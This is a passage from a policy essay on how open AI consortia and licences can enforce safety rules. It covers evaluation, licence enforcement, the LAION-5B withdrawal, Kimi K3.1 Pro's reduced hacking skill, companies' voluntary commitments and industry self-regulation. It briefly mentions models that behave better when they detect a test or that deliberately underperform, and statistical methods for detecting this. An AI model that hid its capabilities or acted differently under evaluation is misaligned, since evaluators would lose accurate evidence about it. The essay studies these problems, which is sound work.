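Keeping test prompts secret makes a grade harder to contest. An MCP maintainer can read a failed test and dispute it, whereas a developer with a poor AILuminate grade can't see which answers failed and has to email MLCommons. Secret prompts also don't help if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, or if the developer later sells a different version.

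Better statistics may help with both problems. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 192 models to eight safety benchmarks, with methods that examiners use to judge how much each question reveals about a student. These methods could detect simple cases of a model deliberately underperforming, or of a company changing the model behind an online service. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score, which cut the cost of testing by at least 97 per cent. At that cost, MLCommons could run weekly tests on the chatbots that companies actually sell, and rely less on the companies' declarations that nothing has changed.

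## What can be enforced once model weights are released

Weekly tests are useful for a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can change or withdraw the chatbot when it does badly. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model in the same way after its release. People who have downloaded the weights can run them on their own machines, share copies and train the model further, which can change how it responds to harmful requests. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) points out that a company hosting a model can cut off users, watch for abuse and improve its safeguards, but loses much of that control once copies of the weights have spread.

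Before release, a consortium that controls the training run, the data or the download repository can enforce its rules by refusing to publish the weights, without having to catch or punish anyone. After release, it has to find each user who breaks a rule and have something to take away from them. In the earlier formula, q falls sharply because people use the model in private, and s falls sharply because they usually want nothing more from the consortium.

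A consortium that only runs the repository can't stop the company that trained the model from uploading it elsewhere. A consortium that supplied the training data could require safety testing as a condition of using the data, but only through a contract. If the consortium trains the model itself, it holds the only copy of the weights until it shares them.

Publishing a corrected version helps with accidents but does little about misuse. If an agent deletes files by mistake, its users will probably install the fix, but someone who downloaded a model to write malware has no reason to replace it with a version that refuses to write it.

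### The AI Alliance's licences

Model weights are normally released with a licence, which can apply to downstream users who have signed nothing. By default, the AI Alliance releases the models it manages under Apache 2.0, which grants irrevocable rights. If the alliance discovered a dangerous use after publishing a model, it could put a stricter licence on the next version, but everyone could keep using the old version under the old terms.

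The boards would therefore have to approve an exception on safety grounds before the AI Alliance could release one of its own models with safe-use terms. The alliance's published rules contain no criteria or timetable for this decision and no instruction for project leaders to look for safety concerns. Foundation models that members run with the alliance's support can carry safe-use terms without such an exception, because the operations committee and the relevant working group leads decide which licence terms to accept when the project joins.

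The alliance might struggle to enforce a stricter licence. Contributors to a managed project keep ownership of their contributions and license them to everybody, so the alliance may own too little of the model to sue a user who breaks the terms.

### Responsible-use licences and who can sue

Many safe-use terms come from Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which let people use a model but forbid a list of harmful uses. An early proposal, *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), encouraged developers to attach such conditions through the intellectual-property licences they already used. OpenRAIL, a variant, allows free commercial use except for the forbidden purposes.

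The restrictions pass down to derivatives. In an example from the RAIL Initiative's *FAQ*, a company that adapts an OpenRAIL model to run a commercial chatbot may sell the chatbot under its own licence, but that licence has to include the original use restrictions.

Licences with use restrictions are fairly common. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Of those, 12.1 per cent had licences with use restrictions and 61.5 per cent had conventional open-source licences. The researchers also ran an online generator that let developers add any of 15 optional restrictions to 10 mandatory ones, and people used it to create more than 300 licences in 14 months. McDuff helped to design the generator and favours such licences, but the paper acknowledges that tools for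 tracking whether users obey them are "severely lacking". Software that can detect a certain model in a program can't easily detect that someone is using the model for fraud.

Only the licensor, usually the developer, can enforce the licence. A woman who finds her face in a fake pornographic video might have a claim against the person who made it under other laws, but not under the licence. A consortium can't sue under the licence either, unless it is the licensor. The RAIL Initiative advises licensors to send a friendly message first, then ask the website hosting the offending model to take it down, and go to court only in exceptional cases. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives two reasons for expecting few lawsuits over downloadable models: the owner can't fully monitor how people use them, and legal action takes a lot of time and money.

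A licensor who sued might well lose. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), copyright probably doesn't protect model weights, which removes the usual basis for a software licence. Contract law may not help either. Someone who gets the weights from a friend may never have agreed to the licence, and US copyright law overrides some contract claims that amount to a ban on copying. The article calls many responsible-use restrictions in open-weight licences "probably unenforceable", pending a test case, and advises developers to rely more on technical measures.

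A large company may obey the restrictions anyway because its lawyers don't want it to be the test case, but legal risk seldom deters people who write malware.

Some early RAIL licences also contained something close to a recall. The licence written for image generators such as Stable Diffusion required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. BigScience, the research collaboration that built the BLOOM language model, had devised the clause for critical failures, where a new version would fix a dangerous fault. Some developers objected that it could force them to pay for every update, even a worse one, and a later version of the licence dropped it. A clause limited to serious faults announced by the model's developer might have met the objection, but it would still have depended on users being willing to update.

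### How restrictions disappear downstream

A restriction can't influence people who never see it. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed licences from datasets to models and from models into software. They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face up to April 2025, then searched GitHub for Python files that mentioned any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes".

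A file might mention a model only in a comment, so the researchers analysed each file's structure and used about 11,000 known patterns to find code that runs the model. This left 6,999 models in 136,375 software repositories. The researchers then used a scanner to identify each repository's licences and a set of rules to determine whether those licences conflicted with the model's.

Of 362,424 links between a model and a software repository, 35.5 per cent had conflicting licences. In 84.9 per cent of these conflicts, a model with an AI-specific licence was used in software under a permissive one. The software kept the model's category of licence in only 0.4 per cent of links from models with AI-specific licences, compared with 6.7 per cent for non-commercial licences and 25.3 per cent for "copyleft" licences, which require derivatives to stay open.

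The 35.5 per cent figure depends heavily on the rules for what counts as a conflict. The rate fell to 1.1 per cent under the rules from an earlier study and to 3.2 per cent under the European Commission's licensing tool. Jewitt and colleagues reasonably argue that the older rules miss the duties in AI-specific licences, especially the duty to pass on the original terms. But their own rules may count too much. For example, a programmer might write a program that fetches a restricted model from Hugging Face when it starts, and put the code under the permissive MIT licence. The repository would contain no weights, and anyone could still read the model's licence on the model's own page. Many lawyers would probably hesitate to call this a breach.

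An altered model is a clearer case because its maker publishes new weights based on the old ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compares the licences of parent models on Hugging Face with those of their descendants. It found a single order of licences that accounted for 84 per cent of the changes, which ran mainly from restrictive licences to permissive and copyleft ones. Seven of the first eight licences in that order were commercial or otherwise restrictive, including versions of the licences for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Gemma's terms require anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, so some of these changes may well be breaches.

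In most of the GitHub conflicts, the programmer could comply and keep the model. Jewitt and colleagues built a tool that suggests compatible licences, and it found at least one for 86.4 per cent of the conflicts between models and repositories. A consortium could run such a tool cheaply on its own projects. Adopting the suggested licences would restore the wording of the restrictions, but the consortium still wouldn't know whether anyone obeyed them.

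### Gates, takedowns and closed accounts

The website that hosts a model often has more practical power than the consortium that developed it. The host controls the page where most people look for the weights, and it can enforce its own terms of service without proving that anyone owns a copyright. Its rules also apply to uploaders who have never joined a consortium.

One tool is gating, which requires people to identify themselves or accept conditions before they can download a file. This gives the developer a record of who took the model and stronger evidence that they agreed to the terms, which helps in enforcing those terms as a contract. Gating controls only downloads from the original source, because an approved user can pass copies to anyone else.

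A host can also take down a model, or close the account of someone who keeps uploading forbidden ones. This stops further downloads from that page, but it doesn't affect copies on people's own machines, and the uploader can try another site.

Hosts have cited licences as grounds for removing models. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed two models relating to China's leader, Xi Jinping, one in 2022 and one in 2023. Its staff publicly cited section 4 of the underlying project's licence. The models' titles, "XiJinPing Singing" and one that called him Winnie the Pooh, suggest they were satirical. Most people who support responsible-use licences are unlikely to have such models in mind. By November 2023 the site's public list of takedown requests from governments and industry had ten entries.

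A consortium that relies on a host therefore also relies on the host's judgement. It can make the host's work easier by reporting specific breaches, such as a derivative model whose licence drops the parent model's restrictions. The host can check this in minutes by comparing the two licences, but it usually can't see what a user does with a model on their own computer.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

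LAION, a German non-profit, compiled LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, each with a text description. Developers used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. He had compared the images with databases of known abuse images using hashes, short codes that identify a file without displaying it. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’*, there were more than 3,000 suspected items, and outside organisations confirmed about a third.

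LAION heard about the report from a journalist the day before it came out. On 19 December 2023 it announced that it was temporarily taking its datasets down (LAION, 2023), and it removed LAION-5B from its own site and Hugging Face. It also asked everyone who had a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links.

The cleaning took eight months. Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada supplied about 16 million hashes, so LAION could find matching links without anyone opening them. LAION (2024) reports removing 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed. On 30 August 2024 it released the result as Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links, in a research version and a stricter one without most of the pornography. Users must give their affiliation and agree to research use before downloading either version, but the Apache 2.0 licence by itself would let an approved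 user republish the list without those requirements.

LAION could not delete the old copies, so it gave their owners a safe way to clean them. Owners can compare their list with the new one and delete any links that the new one lacks. Publishing only the 2,236 bad links would have shown anyone looking for abuse images where to find them. Because LAION also removed tens of millions of other links, the comparison doesn't reveal which ones lead to illegal material.

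The owners had to choose to do this, and some hadn't. Hugging Face disabled at least one third-party copy of what appeared to be the original dataset. Its notice, *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, points visitors to the cleaned version. LAION could not have closed another person's page itself. The Stanford Internet Observatory had warned in *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* that it is hard to clean an open dataset, or stop its distribution, when no central authority hosts it.

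LAION had an advantage over model developers because its dataset held only links. When a website deleted an abusive image, the link stopped working in every copy of the dataset. LAION estimated that about 1,228 of the 2,236 links were probably already dead. But people who had downloaded the images still had them, and deleting an image from a website doesn't change the weights of a model trained on it.

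Thiel therefore called on developers to withdraw the models too, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. One of them, an early version of Stable Diffusion, stayed easy to access until the company Runway removed it the day before Re-LAION-5B appeared.

Earlier withdrawals had even less effect. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites research on three large image collections that their creators had retracted. The collections remained available through file-sharing sites and derived datasets, and researchers used them hundreds of times in papers published months after the retractions. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) describes six such "zombie datasets", which people may use unknowingly because they can remain inside other datasets.

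*Multimodal datasets* also argues against retraction as a remedy, partly because retraction stops researchers from examining what went wrong. That worry is reasonable for a dataset with offensive labels, but no outside researcher needs working links to child abuse material. Re-LAION-5B addresses most of the worry by keeping over 90 per cent of the list of links available. A developer can't clean a model as neatly, because no single number in the weights corresponds to a particular picture.

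### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing a skill before release

A developer can also weaken a dangerous ability during training. Every copy of the weights then includes the change, and users can't turn it off as they could a separate filter, although further training may restore some of the ability. Moonshot, a company in Beijing, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. It planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

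Moonshot noticed that its models became better at finding and exploiting software flaws the longer it trained them, even though it had not set out to teach them hacking. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

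The company then compared the released model with a version that still had this material. Its test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The scores below come from Maier and from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

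| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro with the hacking material left in | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3. Much of the remaining improvement probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot could hardly remove from a model it sells to programmers.

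Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it says K3.1 Pro still trails closed models released at least three months earlier. The company also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. These points are sensible for a single release, but as a general rule, the principle would permit any level of hacking skill once other companies' models had reached it. Even Kimi K3 would have failed the hypothetical 20 per cent limit in the earlier example if the consortium had used Moonshot's test.

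How dangerous a model appears depends heavily on the test. In July 2026 the US and British AI safety institutes tested Kimi K3 on the 41 tasks of another benchmark, ExploitBench, and it failed to run code of its choosing on any of them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The best closed models, with safeguards off, succeeded on an average of 20. K3 may have solved a third of Moonshot's own test because the company gave it hints or because the tasks were easier. A developer that picks the test can therefore influence the result, and a consortium could help by choosing one test for everybody.

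No consortium made Moonshot do any of this. The company may have wanted to avoid trouble with governments, since AsiaOne reports that China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools the week before the announcement. Developers can also delay a release, as Z.ai did with the weights of GLM-5.3. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws, but it became better at exploiting them than the company had planned. A delay gives other people time to repair their software, but it doesn't make the model less dangerous.

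Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison with and without the removal. A consortium could go further and make the comparison a condition of hosting any model with strong programming skills. The developer would have to train part of the model twice, which costs money, but outsiders would learn whether the removal had achieved anything. Without the comparison, a developer could delete a little material, announce the removal and release a model almost as good at hacking.

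### Project Tapestry

The AI Alliance may soon have to make release decisions of its own. In spring 2026 it announced Project Tapestry, in which companies, universities and countries are to train a shared model. BharatGen, an Indian AI developer, has agreed to help lead the work on distributed training.

Under the plan the AI Alliance described in June, a central team will develop a base model. Each participant will adapt its own copy and continue training it on local data, which never has to leave the participant's control. Participants will send improvements to the base model back to the consortium and keep the models they build for their own purposes. A hospital group, for instance, might train its copy on medical records and return only changes that help everyone.

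Participants control the derivatives they build. Christopher Nguyen, the project's chief architect, says in the AI Alliance's launch announcement that they will extend the base in ways they "fully own and control". They also control deployment. The alliance's charity will host the platform and the models the alliance develops with it, under a board of representatives from major contributors.

The documents are much less clear about safety. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* site lists eight work groups, all provisional. The evaluation group is supposed to define what evidence participants must produce before others accept a claim that a model is safe. The security group's responsibilities include "safety-preservation constraints", which might limit how much local training can weaken the base model's safeguards. The site doesn't specify who will decide whether to publish a base model, what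 test it must pass, or what happens to a participant whose own version is unsafe. The project is a few months old, and the governance group is supposed to work out how decisions and certification will operate.

The alliance would have an unusually strong position if it trained the base model from scratch, because nobody else could release it. At first, however, the project may improve an existing open-weight model. If the alliance then refused to publish, it would withhold only the improvements, and anyone could still download the original.

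Sending copies to participants would also give each of them the full weights, perhaps before any public release, and a single leak would make the weights public whatever the others had decided. A contract could require participants to keep the weights secure and test their derivatives before publishing them. Without a separate contract requiring tests, participants could publish untested derivatives if the base model is a managed project under the usual Apache 2.0 licence.

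The project's promise of independence makes strict conditions harder to impose. Participants are to have the right to leave and the ability to operate on their own, and the alliance wants the technical design to protect this so that participants don't have to rely on trust. A country that fears a foreign company could switch off its AI has good reason to want that protection. But under such a design, the consortium couldn't switch off a participant's model even if the model were dangerous.

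The alliance could still withhold the next version of the base model. A participant that depends on regular improvements would lose something valuable, and the loss would grow as its old copy fell behind. This threat would be more effective against a small country with few computers than against a company that could continue the training alone. The alliance could also refuse to certify an unsafe derivative or let it carry the Tapestry name. The alliance would be wise to write these conditions into the participation agreement before it sends out the first base model.

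## How well voluntary safety commitments are kept

If the AI Alliance does write such conditions for Tapestry, their effect will depend heavily on whether participants keep following them once that becomes expensive. Nobody has measured this for an open AI consortium. But researchers have checked whether individual AI companies kept their safety promises to governments and the public, and older industries have a longer record of regulating themselves.

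### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models to find weaknesses, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report what their models could and couldn't do. The White House set no penalties and created no system for checking compliance.

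*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) assesses whether public evidence shows that the 16 companies kept their commitments. The team split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 scores. Random scoring would have produced agreement on about half, so the wording of the commitments left a lot of room for interpretation. The whole team settled the disagreements.

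The average score was about 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and those that signed that September averaged 44.6. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

The date of signing may matter less than it appears. Six of the seven early signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, and those six had the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 per cent, which is below the average for the September group.

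Forum members averaged 74.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for the other companies. Membership may have helped, since the forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies meet such commitments. Its members also include some of the world's richest companies, which can afford to write long safety documents. Most members earned a point for sharing information about risks because they belonged to the forum, but one point adds only 3.3 percentage points to a score.

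Scores on individual promises varied much more than the averages suggest.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share safety information with governments | 2 |
| Test for every type of risk on the White House's list | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
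| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

This pattern mostly fits the earlier compliance condition. With no sanction, s is zero, and a company keeps a promise only if the private benefit b exceeds the cost c. Reporting what a model can do is also advertising, so every company did it. Testing for every listed risk is expensive, and customers rarely ask about it. The last row doesn't fit, because explaining AI to the public is cheap and makes a company look good. The researchers' standard for that indicator may have been too strict.

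The commitment on marking AI-generated images and sound had the highest average, 92.2 per cent. Much of that score came from companies that made no such models and received the points automatically. But the eight that did make them still averaged 83.9 per cent, better than the average for any other commitment. Many of them follow the C2PA standard, and six of the eight sit on C2PA's steering committee. That membership directly helped with the indicator on working with industry peers. It probably also helped with the other indicators, because a consortium had already designed a method that companies could adopt, which lowers c.

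### What a low score means

Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent, but only 17 fits its company scores.) Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none got full marks. Most of them are unlikely to have left such valuable files unguarded, and the study doesn't show that they did.

The companies had promised to protect their weights, but not to publish how they did so. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and publishing details of their defences could help a thief. Anthropic was the only company whose documents mentioned a programme against insider threats, but the study would have recorded the same result if the other 15 companies all had such programmes and kept them confidential.

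Some commitments also barely applied to some companies. Several signatories mostly use other companies' models, and the July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of the time. Meta scored zero on weight security, but a developer that publishes its weights has little left to protect after release.

The scores can also be too generous, because a company can publish a good policy and ignore it. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for instance, earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, since the companies might have taken the same steps without them.

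Outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised, so the study is better evidence about q, the chance that someone detects a breach, than about how often companies break their promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they did to meet it. They also point out that at least one company documented each of the weight-security measures, so others could probably disclose more without helping attackers. A consortium could require such a report from its members with little effort.

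### Promises to pause

Several developers pledged to pause work on their models if the models came close to specified levels of danger, which would be a far greater sacrifice than keeping any of the commitments in the White House study. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such pledges.

The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

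Anthropic originally committed to pausing alone if necessary. It now commits only to considering a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Future of Life Institute warns that conditions like these encourage a race to the bottom.

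The compliance condition predicts, roughly, that a company will keep a pledge to pause while its models are far from the danger level and c is almost zero. When they get close, c becomes enormous while s is still zero, so the company has little reason to keep the pledge. It can also rewrite a pledge it wrote itself, which avoids formally breaking it. A consortium's requirement would be harder to change because no single member could amend it. But five platinum companies could probably outvote everyone else on the AAIF's board and weaken a rule they all found too expensive.

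A conditional pledge isn't necessarily worse than an unconditional one, because if a careful company pauses alone, its customers may move to less careful developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause that would bind several well-funded companies at once, in countries including the United States and China, on terms that everyone could verify. They haven't specified what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would judge. A consortium could usefully work on those details, since it would be much easier to agree on a trigger before any member is close to reaching it.

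Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that its panel includes people who share its concerns. The grades therefore partly reflect what the panel thinks AI companies should do. The changes to the pause pledges are easier to verify because readers can compare the old and new versions of each company's framework.

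Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. It argued that customers who have the weights can build the safety controls their situation requires, and that outsiders can examine the model. The complaint is fair for some of the criteria. One indicator measures whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards through further training, which a developer can hardly do once it has released the weights. But the panel also marked Mistral down for not publishing a safety framework, which a company can do without closing its models. Axios quotes no reply from the other graded companies.

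### What carries over to open consortia

Both studies assess individual companies, most of which keep their best models closed. The results apply most directly to a consortium's guidelines, which carry no sanction, like the companies' voluntary commitments. They are weaker evidence about a requirement that a consortium can enforce by withholding hosting or a certificate.

Many of the companies that made these commitments also belong to the consortia. IBM and Meta, which launched the AI Alliance, scored 53.3 and 66.7 per cent on the White House commitments. Five of the AAIF's eight platinum members (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon) were among the top six scorers, but the index lists three of those five among the companies that weakened their pause pledges. There is little reason to expect these companies to take a consortium's advisory guideline more seriously than a promise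 to the White House.

Open projects have an advantage in checking compliance. Anyone can read the licence, run the tests or download the weights, so the chance of catching a violation can be fairly high for rules about what the project releases. Rules about what happens before release are harder to check, because an outsider who downloads a model can't tell whether the developer kept the weights secure during training or whether a manager overruled a concern that someone raised. Those rules also have to work the first time, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

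### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In the US chemical industry, companies' conduct can be checked as well as their disclosure, because plants must report their toxic emissions to the government. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies were under pressure to show that they could operate safely. The main US trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters, but in the programme's first decade the association did little to punish those that did not fully comply.

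King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared emissions from the plants of Responsible Care members with those from other chemical companies' plants, allowing for size and type of business. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. Because companies chose whether to join, the comparison can't prove that Responsible Care slowed members' reductions, but it does make it hard to argue that the programme produced rapid improvement.

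One explanation is that the programme attracted companies that wanted its reputation more than its rules. Let m be the value of membership to a company after it has paid its dues. A company that has no intention of complying will still join if

m > q·s

because it gains m and risks only the expected penalty. When s is zero, any company that benefits from the name has a reason to join, and companies with bad reputations may benefit most.

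*Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) tested this idea on four trade association programmes. The results suggest that programmes without explicit sanctions tend to attract the more polluting companies, and that a credible threat of expulsion can discourage those companies from joining. The sample is small, and the industries also differed in other ways. Still, this is a good argument for writing the sanctions before recruiting members, because a sanction may keep out the companies most likely to incur it even if the consortium never uses it.

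Like early Responsible Care, the AI Alliance has no published procedure for expelling a member organisation. An AI developer with a poor safety record could join and put the alliance's name on its website without changing its practices.

### Peer inspection in nuclear power

US nuclear operators had more success. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams of experienced engineers, many of them from other companies' plants, to inspect and grade each site. It has shown the grades to the chief executives of all the companies together, so a company with a badly run plant sees its chief executive embarrassed in front of peers.

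In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) concluded that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had helped transform how the nuclear industry managed safety. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all. INPO could also rely on more powerful institutions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down a plant, and the industry's insurer took INPO's assessments into account.

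The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had far more influence over the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, without much effect. In 1987 the commission ordered the shutdown after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put its criticisms to the company's board in much stronger terms, and the company's top executives soon left.

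In the compliance condition, inspections raised q, the regulator and the insurer raised s, and the fear of a shared disaster raised b. The operators' c was unusually low because most were local monopolies at the time and lost no customers by helping each other.

AI consortia have few of these advantages. Their members compete for the same customers, and no consortium sends engineers into a member's offices to watch how it trains a model. INPO dealt with a few dozen companies that ran large, easily identified plants, whereas anyone with a laptop can publish an MCP server. AI companies share some of the risk, since a disaster caused by one open model could lead governments to restrict them all. But a company can hope that the public will blame only the developer responsible.

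A consortium could copy parts of INPO without waiting for a disaster. Engineers from one AAIF member could inspect another member's process for releasing agents, under a confidentiality agreement, and report their findings to that member's chief executive. Insurers could ask for the results when they price insurance for damage caused by agents. Both measures would work best for large companies with a lot to lose.

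### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

A consortium might also influence its members through discussion. Non-profits often join hoping that regular contact will make companies listen to them. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, gave up on this in October 2020 and resigned from the Partnership on AI, whose members included most of the large US technology companies.

In its resignation letter, Access Now said it had not seen the partnership change its corporate members' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted to ban some uses of facial recognition, a position the partnership as a whole did not share. This is one dissatisfied member's account, and it doesn't rule out less visible changes inside the companies. The partnership had no power to compel companies to act, so it could reasonably be judged by the quality of its research and guidance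 as well.

Access Now's departure did the companies very little harm. A non-profit can withdraw its endorsement from a consortium, but that matters only if somebody notices and cares. The same is likely true at the AAIF. Consumer Reports joined it in May 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026), and the Center for Democracy & Technology followed in August. Both are associate members, so neither has a vote.

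The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the safety index, became a silver member of the AAIF in February. This makes it eligible to chair a working group, where it could draft a proposal on agent safety. The platinum companies, three of which the institute had graded, would still decide what to do with the proposal.

### Which open-weight developers have joined

Even a well-designed rule doesn't bind a developer outside the consortium. The AAIF's announcements name nearly all of its 305 members, and those named include some of the leading developers of open-weight models but not others.

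| Developer | AAIF membership | Published safety framework in June 2026 | Overall index grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Gold | No | D- |
| Mistral AI | Silver | No | F |
| Meta | Not in the announcements | Yes | D+ |
| Z.ai | Not in the announcements | No | D- |
| DeepSeek | Not in the announcements | No | F |
| Moonshot | Not in the announcements | Not assessed | Not assessed |

The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that Mistral and the Chinese company Huawei joined in February 2026. Alibaba joined in August, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026), and Ant Group, another Chinese company that releases models, joined in October. The announcements also don't list NVIDIA or the Chinese developer MiniMax, though some of the missing companies may have joined since October.

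The AI Alliance's membership is harder to establish. The page for its trade association lists ten of the alliance's more than 200 members, including IBM, Meta and Hugging Face. None of the ten is a Chinese laboratory, but there could be one among the unlisted members. When the alliance launched in 2023, *Top companies launch the AI Alliance* noted that Mistral was missing, along with Google and Apple.

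Membership in the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) doesn't commit a developer to much. The foundation lists what members receive, including votes, conference discounts and a quota of blog posts, but the list contains no safety duty for members' own models. Alibaba and Mistral could join without publishing a safety framework. The AAIF could add such a duty later if its contract follows the Linux Foundation's usual pattern, which obliges members to follow policies that the board adopts after they join. The agreements for the Linux Foundation's *Financial Services Open Source AI Fund* and for confidential computing both do this.

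The AI Alliance describes its members as "committing resources and providing thought leadership". Companies that pay to join its trade association also fund an AI policy campaign that includes briefings for Congress and US government agencies. The alliance warns on the association's page of "a major threat that regulation could significantly block open source AI models". This campaign gives the alliance a reason to want good safety rules, because it can argue better against new laws if it can show that its members behave responsibly, but also a reason to avoid rules that would reveal how many members do not behave responsibly.

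The gaps in membership matter most for the strongest open models. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro without any consortium requiring it, and it could choose not to next time. Moonshot isn't a member of the AAIF, so the AAIF can't expel it, and Moonshot doesn't need the AAIF's permission to use MCP. A consortium would have to offer such developers something they want, perhaps a certificate that foreign customers trust.

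### The case for voluntary rules

Voluntary rules still have advantages, and the clearest is probably speed. The MCP maintainers took a little over five months to turn a recommendation about unexpected prompts into a binding part of the specification. Few legislatures could have passed a law on the subject in that time, and most legislators would have had to learn about the problem first. The people who write MCP's rules already know which changes will work, and they can correct a mistake in the next version.

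Wang and colleagues criticize the White House commitments but also see benefits in a voluntary approach. Companies can try different ways of meeting the same goal, so everyone can learn which works best. They can also aim for safety itself, while a company facing a fine may concentrate on whatever its lawyers can defend. This argument is strongest when nobody yet knows the right method, as with testing agents, and weaker for well-understood precautions that a company skips to save money.

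A consortium's standards can also apply in countries that a national law can't reach. Huawei belongs to the AAIF, and so does the US Army, as an associate member. A security rule in MCP applies to developers in Shenzhen and Seattle on the same terms, without a treaty. China and the United States are unlikely to agree soon on a common AI law, so technical standards may be among the few safety rules that developers in both countries follow. Because developers follow these standards mainly to make their software work with everyone else's, this approach suits rules about connections between programs better than rules about what a model may do.

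Voluntary commitments can also serve as drafts for later law. The White House signatories intended to keep theirs until regulations covered the same issues. Researchers had trouble scoring the vague parts, which is useful for legislators to know before they put similar wording into a statute. The government seems to have learned too, since its 2024 commitments on sexual abuse images include some of the features that Wang and colleagues recommend.

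Law may in turn improve the voluntary rules. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. However, four of the five had weakened their promises to pause, keeping that decision, the most expensive one, for themselves.

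## How law limits and backs a consortium's rules

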